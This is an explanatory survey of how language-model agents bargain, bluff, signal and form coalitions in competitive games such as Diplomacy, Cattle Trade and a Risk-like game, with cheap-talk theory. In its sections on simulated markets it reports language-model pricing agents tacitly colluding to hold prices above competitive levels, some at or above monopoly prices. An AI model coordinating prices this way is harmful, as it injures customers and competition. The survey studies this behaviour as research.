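# Communication, Persuasion and Coalitions Among Language-Model Agents in Competitive Games

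## Agents, competitive games, and the difference between moves and messages

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of a situation and chooses what to do, turn after turn. Researchers test these agents in competitive games, such as auctions, card games and board games of conquest, because the rules are explicit and the results are easy to score.

In many of these tests, called structured-action benchmarks, the agents can only submit moves in a fixed format, such as a bid or a card, and cannot write to one another. Cattle Trade, a game of bidding and trading, is one example. Other tests also let the agents send messages in ordinary language, so they can argue, make promises, agree to form alliances, and lie.

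### One turn of an agent

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a simplified relative of the board game Risk, which they call C2C. Four players place troops on a map of 12 territories. Each has a secret objective, to control two particular regions of the map, and the first to reach it wins. A turn runs like this:

1. The program assembles a text for the model. It contains the rules, the history of the game as far as this player has seen it, the territories that the player controls or borders, and its secret objective.
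2. The text ends with a list of available actions. The model answers in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. It names one action and fills in the details, for example a territory and a number of armies.
3. One of those details is a "rationale", a short explanation that the other players do not see.
4. The program carries out the action and updates the board. The model then chooses again, until its turn ends.

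The rationale is a form of private reasoning, meaning text that a model writes before it acts and that the other players don't see. In C2C it also serves as memory, because the agent can read its past rationales in the history on later turns.

One of the actions opens a private conversation. The agent names a partner and writes itself a plan of one to three sentences. The game pauses while the two players alternate messages, until one of them stops or they reach eight messages. The turn then resumes, and the agent can do what it agreed to do or something else.

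A move is an action that the game's rules recognise and that changes the state of the game, such as placing two armies on a territory. A message is text sent to other players that changes nothing in the game by itself. A player who sends "I will not attack you this turn" remains free to attack. In C2C, a player can also place armies on an opponent's territory as a gift. Like a message, the gift may work as a declaration of friendship, but it is a move because the opponent now has more troops.

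### Diplomacy

Much of the evidence on talking agents comes from Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer finished designing in 1954. Seven players each command one of the Great Powers of Europe before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. Under the rules of the current publisher, Renegade Game Studios (2023), a player who controls 18 centres after an autumn turn wins. The surviving players can also agree to share a draw.

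In Diplomacy, players talk for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may say anything, openly or in private. Then each player secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. No rule enforces a promise, and *Introduction to Diplomacy* (Calhamer, 1975) states that "nothing said is binding".

All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so a lone attacker cannot drive out a unit that stays put. It needs "support" from another unit, which gives up its own move to lend its strength. If a French army moves from Marseilles to Burgundy with the support of a second army in Gascony, it attacks with a strength of two and dislodges an unsupported German army in Burgundy.

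The supporting unit may belong to a different player, but its owner must name the exact move it supports. If an army in Bohemia supports an army in Munich into Silesia, and the Munich army goes to Tyrolia instead, the support fails. Since orders stay secret until everyone reveals them, two players who want to attack together must settle the details beforehand or guess.

In one of the rulebook's worked examples, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. Germany, expecting an empty province, has ordered an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. Neither unit can move, so Germany wastes a turn with both. Russia's message had no direct effect on the board, but it influenced Germany's orders.

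Players call the talk "press". In press Diplomacy they can exchange messages, while no-press Diplomacy keeps the same map and movement rules but removes the messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) defines the silent version as one with no "dedicated communication channel" between players. Players can still signal through their orders, which everyone sees once they are revealed. An unrequested support, for example, can show that a player wants an ally. Paquette and colleagues trained their program, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games. Research on the press version came later and owes much to progress in language models, according to *Richelieu* (2024), a paper on a Diplomacy agent that improves through self-play.

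An ordinary language model can now play the press version without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote a program for this, and its agents talk and order in separate steps:

- The model reads the board as text, together with a private diary and a list that rates each other power on five steps from "Enemy" to "Ally". It then writes messages to single powers or to all of them.
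- After negotiating, it writes a private summary. The instructions ask for the agreements it has made, the orders it intends to give, and whether it means to keep its word.
- It reasons in writing about its orders and returns them in the game's notation. "A Par-Pic", for instance, sends an army from Paris to Picardy.

According to the prompt, the model will not see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so anything missing from the summary may have no effect on the board. The game engine also rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid. When the model gives no usable answer, the program tries again. If that fails, the unit holds its position by default or, in a negotiation, the player stays silent.

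An agent's play depends on both the model and the text it is given. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their instructions in increasingly aggressive terms, the share of "hold" orders from Mistral-Small, a small model, fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten as France with the most aggressive wording, up from three. In a separate test, its orders succeeded more often when the prompt left out earlier orders. This complicates any comparison of agents with and without messages, because a message channel also gives the model more to read.

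### Zero-sum games, mixed-motive games and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. Econlib describes their interests as being in total conflict.

Calhamer gives a small example from Diplomacy. Italy owns two centres, Tunis and Naples, and Italy and Turkey each have one fleet that can reach either. If both fleets head for the same centre, they block each other and Italy loses nothing. Otherwise, Turkey takes a centre from Italy.

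| | Italy orders Tunis | Italy orders Naples |
|---|---|---|
| **Turkey orders Tunis** | No change | Turkey +1, Italy −1 |
| **Turkey orders Naples** | Turkey +1, Italy −1 | No change |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. No fixed pair of orders in the table is an equilibrium. If Turkey were sure to attack Naples, Italy would cover Naples, and Turkey would then do better to attack Tunis. The equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal chances, which gains Turkey a centre half the time. Talking is of little use here, since any true statement about one's own order would help only the opponent.

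In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Diplomacy, for example, opens with twelve unowned supply centres. Calhamer points out that two players who divide the nearby ones amicably can both occupy them quickly. Two players who collide may reach the same division a couple of turns later, after falling behind the other players. Each wants the larger share, but both want to avoid the collision. According to the background paper on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, the economist Thomas Schelling held that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflict and common interest.

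A game with more than two players can be competitive and still let some players gain together. Diplomacy has a fixed number of centres, so once all of them are owned, every gain is somebody's loss, but two players can still gain at the expense of a third. The same holds in C2C, where only one player can win but two players may need different regions. This is why players in competitive games form coalitions, in which they coordinate their moves for joint advantage.

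Common interests also tend to produce more than one equilibrium. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* gives the example of two people dividing $100. Each proposes a whole-dollar share for themselves without knowing the other's proposal. In the usual version, both receive what they asked for if the total is no more than $100, and otherwise neither gets anything. Every pair of proposals that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, because a player who asked for less would lose money and one who asked for more would ruin the deal. The theory gives no basis for expecting 50 and 50 rather than 70 and 30, but a message exchanged beforehand might.

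This matters for programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. That guarantee does not hold with seven players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA, a program that learned without human games, reached superhuman strength in a two-player zero-sum version of *no-press* Diplomacy but played poorly in the seven-player game with agents other than itself. A plausible explanation is that DORA had settled into habits that the other players did not share, and in the no-press game it could not send messages to agree on new ones.

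### Types of channel

"The agents can talk" covers quite different arrangements. The table compares Diplomacy among people with the two programs described above.

| | Diplomacy at the table | Duffy and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reads a message** | Anyone the sender chooses, plus eavesdroppers | One power or all | One opponent |
| **When players talk** | Before each set of movement orders | Before each set of movement orders | During a player's turn, between its moves |
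| **Limit** | 30 minutes, then 15 | Three rounds before each set of orders | One conversation opened per turn, up to eight messages |
| **Are promises binding?** | No | No | No |

In a public channel, everyone reads the same promise and can hold it against its author later. Private channels let a player make incompatible promises to different people. Calhamer describes players who agree with everyone before the first move and decide which agreements to break only when writing their orders.

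Timing affects what a promise can cover. In Diplomacy, negotiation ends before anyone commits to an order, so each player must act without seeing whether the other has kept the bargain. In C2C, play is sequential, so an agent can attack first and negotiate afterwards, or watch what its partner does before reciprocating.

The order in which players write messages also matters. Duffy and colleagues have all players write at once within a round, so players can't answer a new proposal until the next round. A proposal, a counteroffer and an acceptance therefore take all three rounds. The two players in a C2C conversation write alternately and can bargain for longer, but each player can open only one conversation per turn and so has to choose a partner.

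A textbook chapter from Macmillan gives the standard distinction that in a noncooperative game nobody can enforce an agreement, even if the players are allowed to communicate. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked when they are sent. Designers can also make agreements enforceable. *Richelieu* mentions DeepMind's work on Diplomacy agents that negotiate through predefined contracts, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest that a later version of C2C could remove troops from players who break a deal. When the rules enforce a contract, accepting it is a move, even if the player does so in words, because it restricts what the player may do next.

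### What changes when agents can talk

Letting agents talk as well as move can change how they play, who wins, and what a test of them shows, but these need not change together. Agents may write many messages and still give the orders they would have given in silence. They may also play quite differently while the same models keep winning. A record of messages can reveal a broken promise that a list of moves would not contain, whether or not the promise affected the result.

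Experiments in this field quickly become outdated. Duffy and colleagues presented their program in August 2025, with models such as OpenAI's o3, Kimi-K2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. O'Neill and colleagues followed in April 2026 with six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Only one of the six, GPT-4.1 Mini, had appeared in the earlier experiments. Anyone reporting a win rate or a share of broken promises should therefore name the models and give the date, because readers could otherwise easily mistake a weakness of older models for a property of language-model agents in general.

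## What structured-action benchmarks record and what they leave out

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) turns a 1985 card game by Rüdiger Koltze into a test for language-model agents. Players compete to collect sets of animals by bidding in auctions and making each other hidden offers. They can bluff, but they cannot send each other messages.

### How Cattle Trade works

The game has ten kinds of animal, with four cards of each. A complete set is worth between 10 points (chickens) and 1,000 points (horses), and an incomplete set is worth nothing. A player's score is the total value of its complete sets multiplied by the number of those sets. Three sets worth a total of 1,250 therefore score 3,750, slightly more than the 3,600 scored by two sets worth a total of 1,800.

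Money comes in cards worth 0, 10, 50, 100, 200 or 500 coins. Nobody gives change, so a player who owes 60 and holds only a 100 card pays 100. Everyone starts with 90 coins and two zero cards, and receives more money whenever a donkey comes up for auction.

On its turn, a player either holds an auction or challenges an opponent to a trade.

In an auction, the active player turns over an animal card and the others bid for it. In each round, all bidders bid or pass at the same time, and the highest bid becomes the price to beat. The auction ends when everyone passes in the same round. The auctioneer can then sell the card to the highest bidder or use the "buy-right" to keep it by paying that bidder the amount of the bid. The auctioneer can therefore make more money from a high bid or keep the animal cheaply after a low one. If the winner bid more money than it has, everyone sees how much it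 has and the auction restarts.

In a trade challenge, the active player chooses an opponent who owns the same kind of animal and places money cards face down. The opponent sees the number of cards but not their value. It can accept, taking the money unseen and giving up its animal, or make a hidden counter-offer. After a counter-offer, the two players swap the money they offered, and whoever offered more wins the animal. The money cards include zeros for bluffing. An offer made only of zeros wins the animal for nothing if the opponent accepts, but loses to a counter-offer of 10 coins.

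The agent picks the cards itself and returns its choice in JSON. To try for Player 3's cow with 20 coins and two zeros, it would write:

```
{"reasoning": "...",
 "target_player": 3,
 "animal": "cow",
 "offer_cards": [10, 10, 0, 0]}
```

Player 3 then learns that someone wants its cow and has put down four cards. The other players' prompts include neither the reasoning nor the notes that each agent keeps from turn to turn.

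### What the games showed

Müller and Müller ran 242 games with four players each. In 60 games all the players were language models, and in 168 a single model faced three rule-based programs. They added the other 14 later to include Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven models were cheap to run and played at low reasoning effort. The models' instructions contained the rules and an order to play optimally, but no advice on strategy.

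The three programs use simple strategies. TrackerAgent counts cards, estimates how much money the other players have and bids just above what they could afford on that estimate. SetRaceAgent tries to complete sets at almost any price. EconomyAgent limits its spending.

The main ranking uses 98 of the games. Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9% of those it played. TrackerAgent came second with 53.6%, ahead of the other six models. The table lists all ten agents from strongest to weakest.

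| Agent | Offers made only of zeros | Auctions in which it bid more than it had | Points per coin spent (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 0.00% | 1.77 |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 27.0% | 0.00% | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.0% | 0.35% | 1.46 |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 23.0% | 0.00% | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% | 0.43% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 17.0% | 0.49% | 0.70 |
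| GPT-5.4 Nano | 15.2% | 0.47% | 0.74 |
| EconomyAgent (program) | 30.6% | 0.00% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 0.87% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 25.7% | 1.20% | 0.23 |

Müller and Müller count an offer as a bluff if it contains only zero cards. By that measure, the language models bluffed in 7.0% to 25.7% of their offers and the programs in 23.0% to 30.6%. The bluffing rate has little to do with success. TrackerAgent and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bluffed about equally often, but one came second and the other last. Careful spending correlates much more closely with the ranking. Nobody has yet shown whether this holds for stronger models, which Müller and Müller suggest testing next.

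The bluff rate is exact, but it does not measure deception. An offer of one 10 and three zeros can mislead an opponent but is not counted as a bluff. Gemini 3 Flash also made all-zero offers to opponents with no money left, which count as bluffs but work even if the opponent knows what is in them, because an opponent without money can at best tie and the challenger wins after three ties.

The auction records also show what an agent did but not why. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its bid from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding. Müller and Müller suspect that it mistook its own bid for a competitor's, but they say they cannot rule out a deliberate choice from a single record.

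### Why designers leave messages out

Müller and Müller say that Cattle Trade could be extended with chat between agents, which would bring in the "coalition signalling, persuasion, relationship management" that they say the current format excludes. Their table comparing Cattle Trade with six earlier benchmarks has columns for bargaining, bluffing and even the buy-right, but none for messages. Werewolf, in which players accuse each other in conversation, therefore gets the same tick for bluffing as Cattle Trade, in which players bluff with cards.

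They do not say why they left chat out, but the practical advantages are easy to see in their design:

- **Exact logs.** Every bid, offer and counter-offer is a number or a card. A researcher can calculate an overbidding rate without deciding what anybody meant. To find a broken promise in a conversation, someone must first decide that a sentence was a promise and which later moves would have kept it.
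- **Cheap scoring.** A short program can compute all the measures. Messages would need extra calls to the model and usually a judge to classify them. Gemini 3 Flash already produced about 275,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per game without talking to anyone.
- **Repeatability.** The rule-based programs apply the same rules in every game, which makes them a stable yardstick. They could not hold a conversation in ordinary language, so adding chat would mean replacing them or leaving them silent.

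Paquette and colleagues chose no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages, so that they could first build an agent that understood the game without the added difficulty of learning language.

Other recent tests differ in how much the agents can find out about each other. In ALYMPICS (2025), as Müller and Müller describe it, five agents compete for a scarce resource in repeated auctions, with no bargaining or bluffing. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, allowed even less contact, with each agent making a single choice without seeing anyone else's. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four agents set prices in the same market and see what the others had charged. GAMEBoT (2025) and lmgame-Bench (2026) are collections of varied games, so they have no single place in this comparison.

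| | What agents do | What they see of the others | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinishaw and colleagues | Make one choice, all at the same time | Nothing | None |
| Müller and Müller | Bid and offer cards for 50 to 60 turns | Animals, number of money cards, leading bids | None |
| Lee | Set a price in each of 200 periods | All prices from the last 20 periods | None |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Place and move troops | Part of the history of moves | Private conversations |

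### Signals carried by moves

A format without messages excludes verbal signals, but players can still bluff, as the zero cards show. They can also signal through any moves that other players can see, since a move can reveal something about a player's intentions.

A move can be evidence of a player's intentions when the player gives something up to make it. Economists call an act a costly signal when someone with different intentions would lose too much by imitating it. Support in Diplomacy is an example, because the supporting unit gives up its own move. A player who meant to attack a neighbour immediately would have wanted that unit for its own use. Supporting the neighbour is therefore some evidence of goodwill, although the player may still attack a turn later.

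No-press players have developed a small set of orders that serve as signals. According to Paquette and colleagues, they declare war by placing their units threateningly, and suggest a move to another player by ordering support for it. They can also signal with orders that are impossible to carry out. For example, Russia may order its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, which is far out of its reach, to suggest that France attack England. A player who wants a draw may order a convoy to Switzerland.

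Players can use these impossible orders as signals only in versions of the game that show invalid orders to everyone, even though the orders have no effect. Some versions accept only valid orders, which prevents this. Benchmark designers make the same choice when they decide whether the program should publish, correct or reject a faulty move. In Cattle Trade, the program rounds bids down to a multiple of 10 and replaces an invalid trading partner with a valid one, so the other players see neither mistake.

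Past orders help to predict what people will do. Paquette and colleagues trained one version of DipNet on the board alone and another on the board plus the previous orders. The second version was only slightly more accurate at predicting a single human order (61.3% against 60.3%), but the gap was larger for support orders given to the sixteenth unit in a sequence (32.2% against 25.9%). This does not prove that the players were signalling, since most of the games in the dataset were press games with the messages removed, and the orders may reflect alliances the players had arranged by talking.

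A signal sent through moves also works only if both sides read it the same way, and human players learned the conventions for reading moves from each other. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) listed as an open question how programs that learn by playing could learn to communicate their intentions through their actions.

### Keeping prices high without talking

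Most of the evidence on language-model agents that coordinate through their moves comes from simulated markets. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) distinguishes overt collusion, in which sellers discuss their plans, from tacit collusion, in which they show they are willing to coordinate without discussing it.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, started this line of work. They had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. In this market, the equilibrium price for a single round is 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92.

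The agents consistently charged more than the equilibrium price. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods when told in the prompt that a lower price usually sells more. With a second prompt that only repeated the goal of long-run profit, they charged even more, in some runs exceeding the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues reran the second version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found a median price of 1.72, a little over halfway between the equilibrium and monopoly prices.

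On average, an agent lowered its price after its competitor did and kept it lower for several periods, with the reaction gradually fading. This pattern can keep prices high because each firm has reason to expect that a price cut will start a price war. To test whether the agents' written concerns about price wars influenced their pricing, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plan in early periods of finished runs with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence of influence than the text alone, since a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choice.

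If prices work as signals, hiding them should make coordination harder. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what the agents could see. They started from a set-up close to that of Fish and colleagues, in which prices were high. Hiding the competitor's price, or replacing the detailed history with a summary, lowered prices more than any other single change. Limiting the agents to a fixed list of 21 prices made little difference. The researchers ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

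Bichler and colleagues also report a run in which a simple rule led a language-model agent to raise its prices. The rule raised its own price by one step after a sale and lowered it after no sale. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price. Equal prices split the customers, so the rule made a sale every period and kept raising its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the highest permitted price in period 21 and stayed there.

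Other opponents exploit a high price instead of following it. One learning program kept its price slightly below the language-model agent's high price, which the agent gave up after about 200 periods. The program took 71% of the combined profit over the full 300 periods. In the four-firm market Lee describes, if one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three hold the monopoly price of about 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and theirs falls to 0.08. Holding a high price is therefore a costly signal that is profitable only if the others respond.

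Lee used small models from four developers, and when all four firms ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured on average 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms run by GPT-5 Nano charged the highest prices but captured none of that profit, because their prices drifted past the monopoly level and they lost customers. These agents' plans contained no calculation of profit. A high price on its own is therefore weak evidence of coordination.

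The opening price mattered a great deal. Every Gemini agent began at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price, and prices usually fell from there. But in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price settled at its opening level of 3.00. Each firm then earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents, which could not discuss the price with each other, described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

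Lee's results also cast some doubt on punishment as the explanation. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a competitor's new price cut only about one time in five. In markets with several models, the Gemini firms held the highest prices and earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek firms that charged slightly less. Fish and colleagues' two GPT-4 agents reacted to each other more systematically, so the mechanism may depend on the model or on whether the market has two firms or four.

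Tacit coordination also depends on how the agents value the future. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a patient agent with one told to maximise only immediate profit, and found that high prices became harder to sustain. Fish and colleagues had earlier told both agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later, and the average price barely changed. These results are compatible if agents with a mild preference for early profit still have some reason to avoid a price war and agents that completely disregard the future have none.

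The same can happen in auctions, a setting closer to Cattle Trade. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. When the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below the item's value, and each earned on average 11.5% of that value per auction. When the prompt stressed that higher bids win more often, they bid almost the full value and earned 0.6%.

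### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can sometimes coordinate without observing each other. Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models in single-round games. Each agent knew the payoffs and that the others were copies of the same model. In one of their examples, two agents both choose A and receive 3 and 2. If they had randomised independently, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, their expected payoff would have been only 1.2 each.

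To compare results across games, Sinishaw and colleagues converted the joint payoff into a score. If *a* is the agents' joint payoff, *N* the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium and *O* the best possible joint payoff, any result above *N* scores (*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*). A score of 1 is the best possible outcome, and 0 matches that equilibrium. Results below *N* receive negative scores, down to −1. They also changed the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like coordination.

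In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash got a perfect score in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and around 0.5 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the other eleven models, all small and open-weight, did better than the equilibrium when both players needed to choose the same action.

Several of these small models did very badly when the players needed to choose different actions, scoring below −0.5. Two copies with the same information tend to reason the same way, so they pick the same option. The two larger models avoided this problem, but Sinishaw and colleagues could not separate the models' ability from differences in how the companies run them.

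Games between teams were harder. With two or three agents per team and three possible actions, most models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. The exception was a game in which each team only needed enough of its members to choose a particular action. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run Gemini or GPT on the team games because of the cost, so it is unknown whether these larger models would also have scored below the equilibrium.

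None of this involves signalling, since no agent sees another's move before choosing. Researchers who have several copies of one model play together should therefore be careful about treating matching behaviour as a sign of communication. When agents can watch each other, they can also coordinate without being copies of the same model. In Lee's experiment, markets that mixed different models captured 31% of the extra monopoly profit on average, compared with 40% for markets with a single model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

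### Could two Cattle Trade players form an alliance?

Suppose Players 1 and 2 would both do better if they never bid against each other. Player 3 is auctioning a sheep. Player 1 would pay up to 100 coins for it, Player 2 up to 90 and Player 4 up to 40. Player 1 has to offer about 100 if all three bid, but 50 is enough if Player 2 stays out.

The saving is not guaranteed, because Player 3, the auctioneer, has the buy-right and can now keep the sheep by paying Player 1 only 50 coins. An alliance that holds prices down also makes it cheaper for the auctioneer to refuse the sale.

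Player 1 would also have trouble noticing the favour. The sample prompts show bidders the current price and who is leading, but not who passed or made a lower bid. Even if Player 1 worked out that Player 2 had passed, Player 2 could have had other reasons. It may be short of money, which the others can't check because they see only how many money cards it has. It may also have no use for a sheep, since a set needs all four cards and other players may already hold some of them.

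If two players divided the animals between them, this would be easier to see, because everyone's animals are public. Lee cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two agents selling two products divided the market this way without communicating, each withdrawing from the product the other could make more cheaply. In Cattle Trade, two players might base a similar division on the first few cards, with one collecting cows and the other horses. But a player acting alone would also concentrate on the animals it already has, so the pattern would not show that the two had an understanding.

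A player can send a clearer signal through a trade challenge. If both players own a chicken, Player 1 could offer Player 2 200 coins for its chicken, even though the full set is worth only 10 points. Player 2 receives the money whether it accepts or makes a counter-offer, and knows who sent it. According to the rules in the prompt, if Player 2 counters, the amounts stay private and the other players learn only who won. The overpayment would then work as a private signal, even though the game has no private messages.

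Player 2 might still take it for a mistake, because overpaying is common in these games. When Gemini 3 Flash won a challenge against a counter-offer, it had typically put down about three times what it needed. Player 2 would have to answer in a way Player 1 could recognise, such as challenging only Players 3 and 4 for several turns when Player 1 was an equally good target. With chat, Player 1 could propose the whole arrangement in a sentence, though Player 2 would still have to decide whether to believe it. Only one of them can finish first, so each would also have to expect the other to stop cooperating near the end.

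A researcher could investigate such an alliance more easily than the players could, because the log contains every bid and the program tracks everyone's money. The published measures would not reveal it, since they describe how each agent bids and trades in general rather than how it treats a particular opponent. A researcher could start by comparing how often Player 2 bids against Player 1 and against Player 4 when Player 2 has similar money and animals.

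Fish and colleagues' method of restarting a run would allow a more direct test. A researcher could return to an auction that Player 1 was leading, name Player 4 as the leader instead, and let Player 2 choose again. If Player 2 repeatedly passes when Player 1 leads and bids when Player 4 leads, it is holding back for Player 1 in particular. Repeating the test with Players 1 and 2 swapped would show whether Player 1 does the same for Player 2.

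## When a costless message can be believed

If Cattle Trade players could chat, a promise not to bid against a rival would be cheap talk, since it would cost nothing and bind nobody. The rival could still judge the promise by considering what the sender would gain by lying.

Contrary to two common views, *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that costless messages can sometimes be believed, even though lying carries no direct penalty, and that players who can talk won't always reach a good outcome. A message doesn't change anyone's payoff by itself, but the listener's response does. If the two players' interests are close enough, a mistake the listener makes by acting on false information hurts the sender too.

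### Messages about what the sender knows

In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

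In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what happens when the sender's and receiver's interests differ by a limited amount. A simple version of their model fits a request for help in C2C, the conquest game in which players see only the territories they hold or border.

Suppose one agent, the sender, asks another, the receiver, for troops. Only the sender knows its need, *t*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to send exactly *t*, but the sender wants to receive *t* + *b*, where *b* is a constant bias that both players know. If the receiver sends *y*, its loss is (*y* − *t*)² and the sender's loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)².

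The receiver cannot rely on an exact figure. If the receiver believed every figure, the sender would add *b* to its true need. If the receiver subtracted an amount to correct for this, the sender would add that amount as well.

A vaguer message can work. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high":

1. The sender says "low" if its need is below some cut-off *m*, and "high" otherwise.
2. The receiver sends the average need for the message it hears, which is *m*/2 after "low" and (1 + *m*)/2 after "high".
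3. A sender whose need is exactly *m* must find the two responses equally good. The amount it wants, *m* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them, so *m* + *b* = (2*m* + 1)/4.
4. Solving for the cut-off gives *m* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The receiver sends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender with a need of 0.2 would like to receive 0.3, but its only possible exaggeration, "high", would bring it 0.65. That is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so the sender tells the truth. The exchange reduces the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the sender's from 0.093 to 0.041.

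As the bias *b* grows, the "low" range shrinks, and it disappears at *b* = 1/4. From that point the sender would always say "high", so the message conveys no information. More precise communication requires closer interests. For example, three different messages can work only if *b* is below 1/12.

Even when messages could be informative, the players may fail to use them. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to write anything informative, and the receiver is then right to ignore uninformative messages. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general result that if the players can support some number of different messages in equilibrium, they can also support any smaller number.

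Farrell and Rabin consider babbling implausible when the players share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language models learn these meanings from human text, so two agents that have never met don't need to invent a code.

### Messages about what the sender will do

In competitive games, many messages are about future moves rather than hidden facts. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to have dinner together at one of several restaurants. Susan says that she is going to a particular one. They propose two tests of whether Roberto should believe her:

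- A message is **self-committing** if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. If Susan thinks Roberto will go to that restaurant, she wants to go there too.
- A message is **self-signalling** if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true, and only then. If Susan were going somewhere else, she would not want to send Roberto to the wrong place.

The message passes both tests, so Roberto can believe it. In some other two-player games, "I will cooperate" fails at least one of them. The table below gives the sender's payoffs in three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means working hard on a joint project. In the other two games, it means hunting a stag, which takes two people, rather than hunting rabbits.

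| | Both cooperate | Only the receiver cooperates | Only the sender cooperates | Neither cooperates | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | No | No |
| **Ordinary stag hunt** | 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Yes | Nearly |
| **Aumann's variant** | 9 | 8 | 0 | 7 | Yes | No |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the sender earns more by not cooperating, whatever the receiver does, so it would break a promise to cooperate even if the receiver believed it. The sender also wants the receiver to cooperate, so it would make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it.

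In the ordinary stag hunt, a sender who expects the receiver to hunt stag wants to hunt stag too. A sender who plans to hunt rabbits gets 7 whatever the receiver does, so it gains nothing by lying. It also loses nothing by lying, which is why the message is only nearly self-signalling. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) includes this safe option, whose payoff does not depend on what the others do, in its definition of a stag hunt.

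The economist Robert Aumann raised the payoff for hunting rabbits alone from 7 to 8. With this change, a sender who plans to hunt rabbits prefers the receiver to hunt stag, because that leaves the sender all the rabbits. The sender would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever it planned to do. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann concluded that the receiver learns nothing from the promise, even though neither player would gain by switching alone if both were hunting stag. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of the argument but suspected that talk would still help the players coordinate a good deal.

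*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested this with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds against ten different opponents, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", knowing they could then do something else.

| | Ordinary stag hunt | Aumann's variant |
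|---|---|---|
| **Both took the risky option, without messages** | 2% | 5.5% |
| **Both took the risky option, with messages** | 70% | 18.5% |
| **The two chose differently, without messages** | 30% | 27% |
| **The two chose differently, with messages** | 13.5% | 47% |

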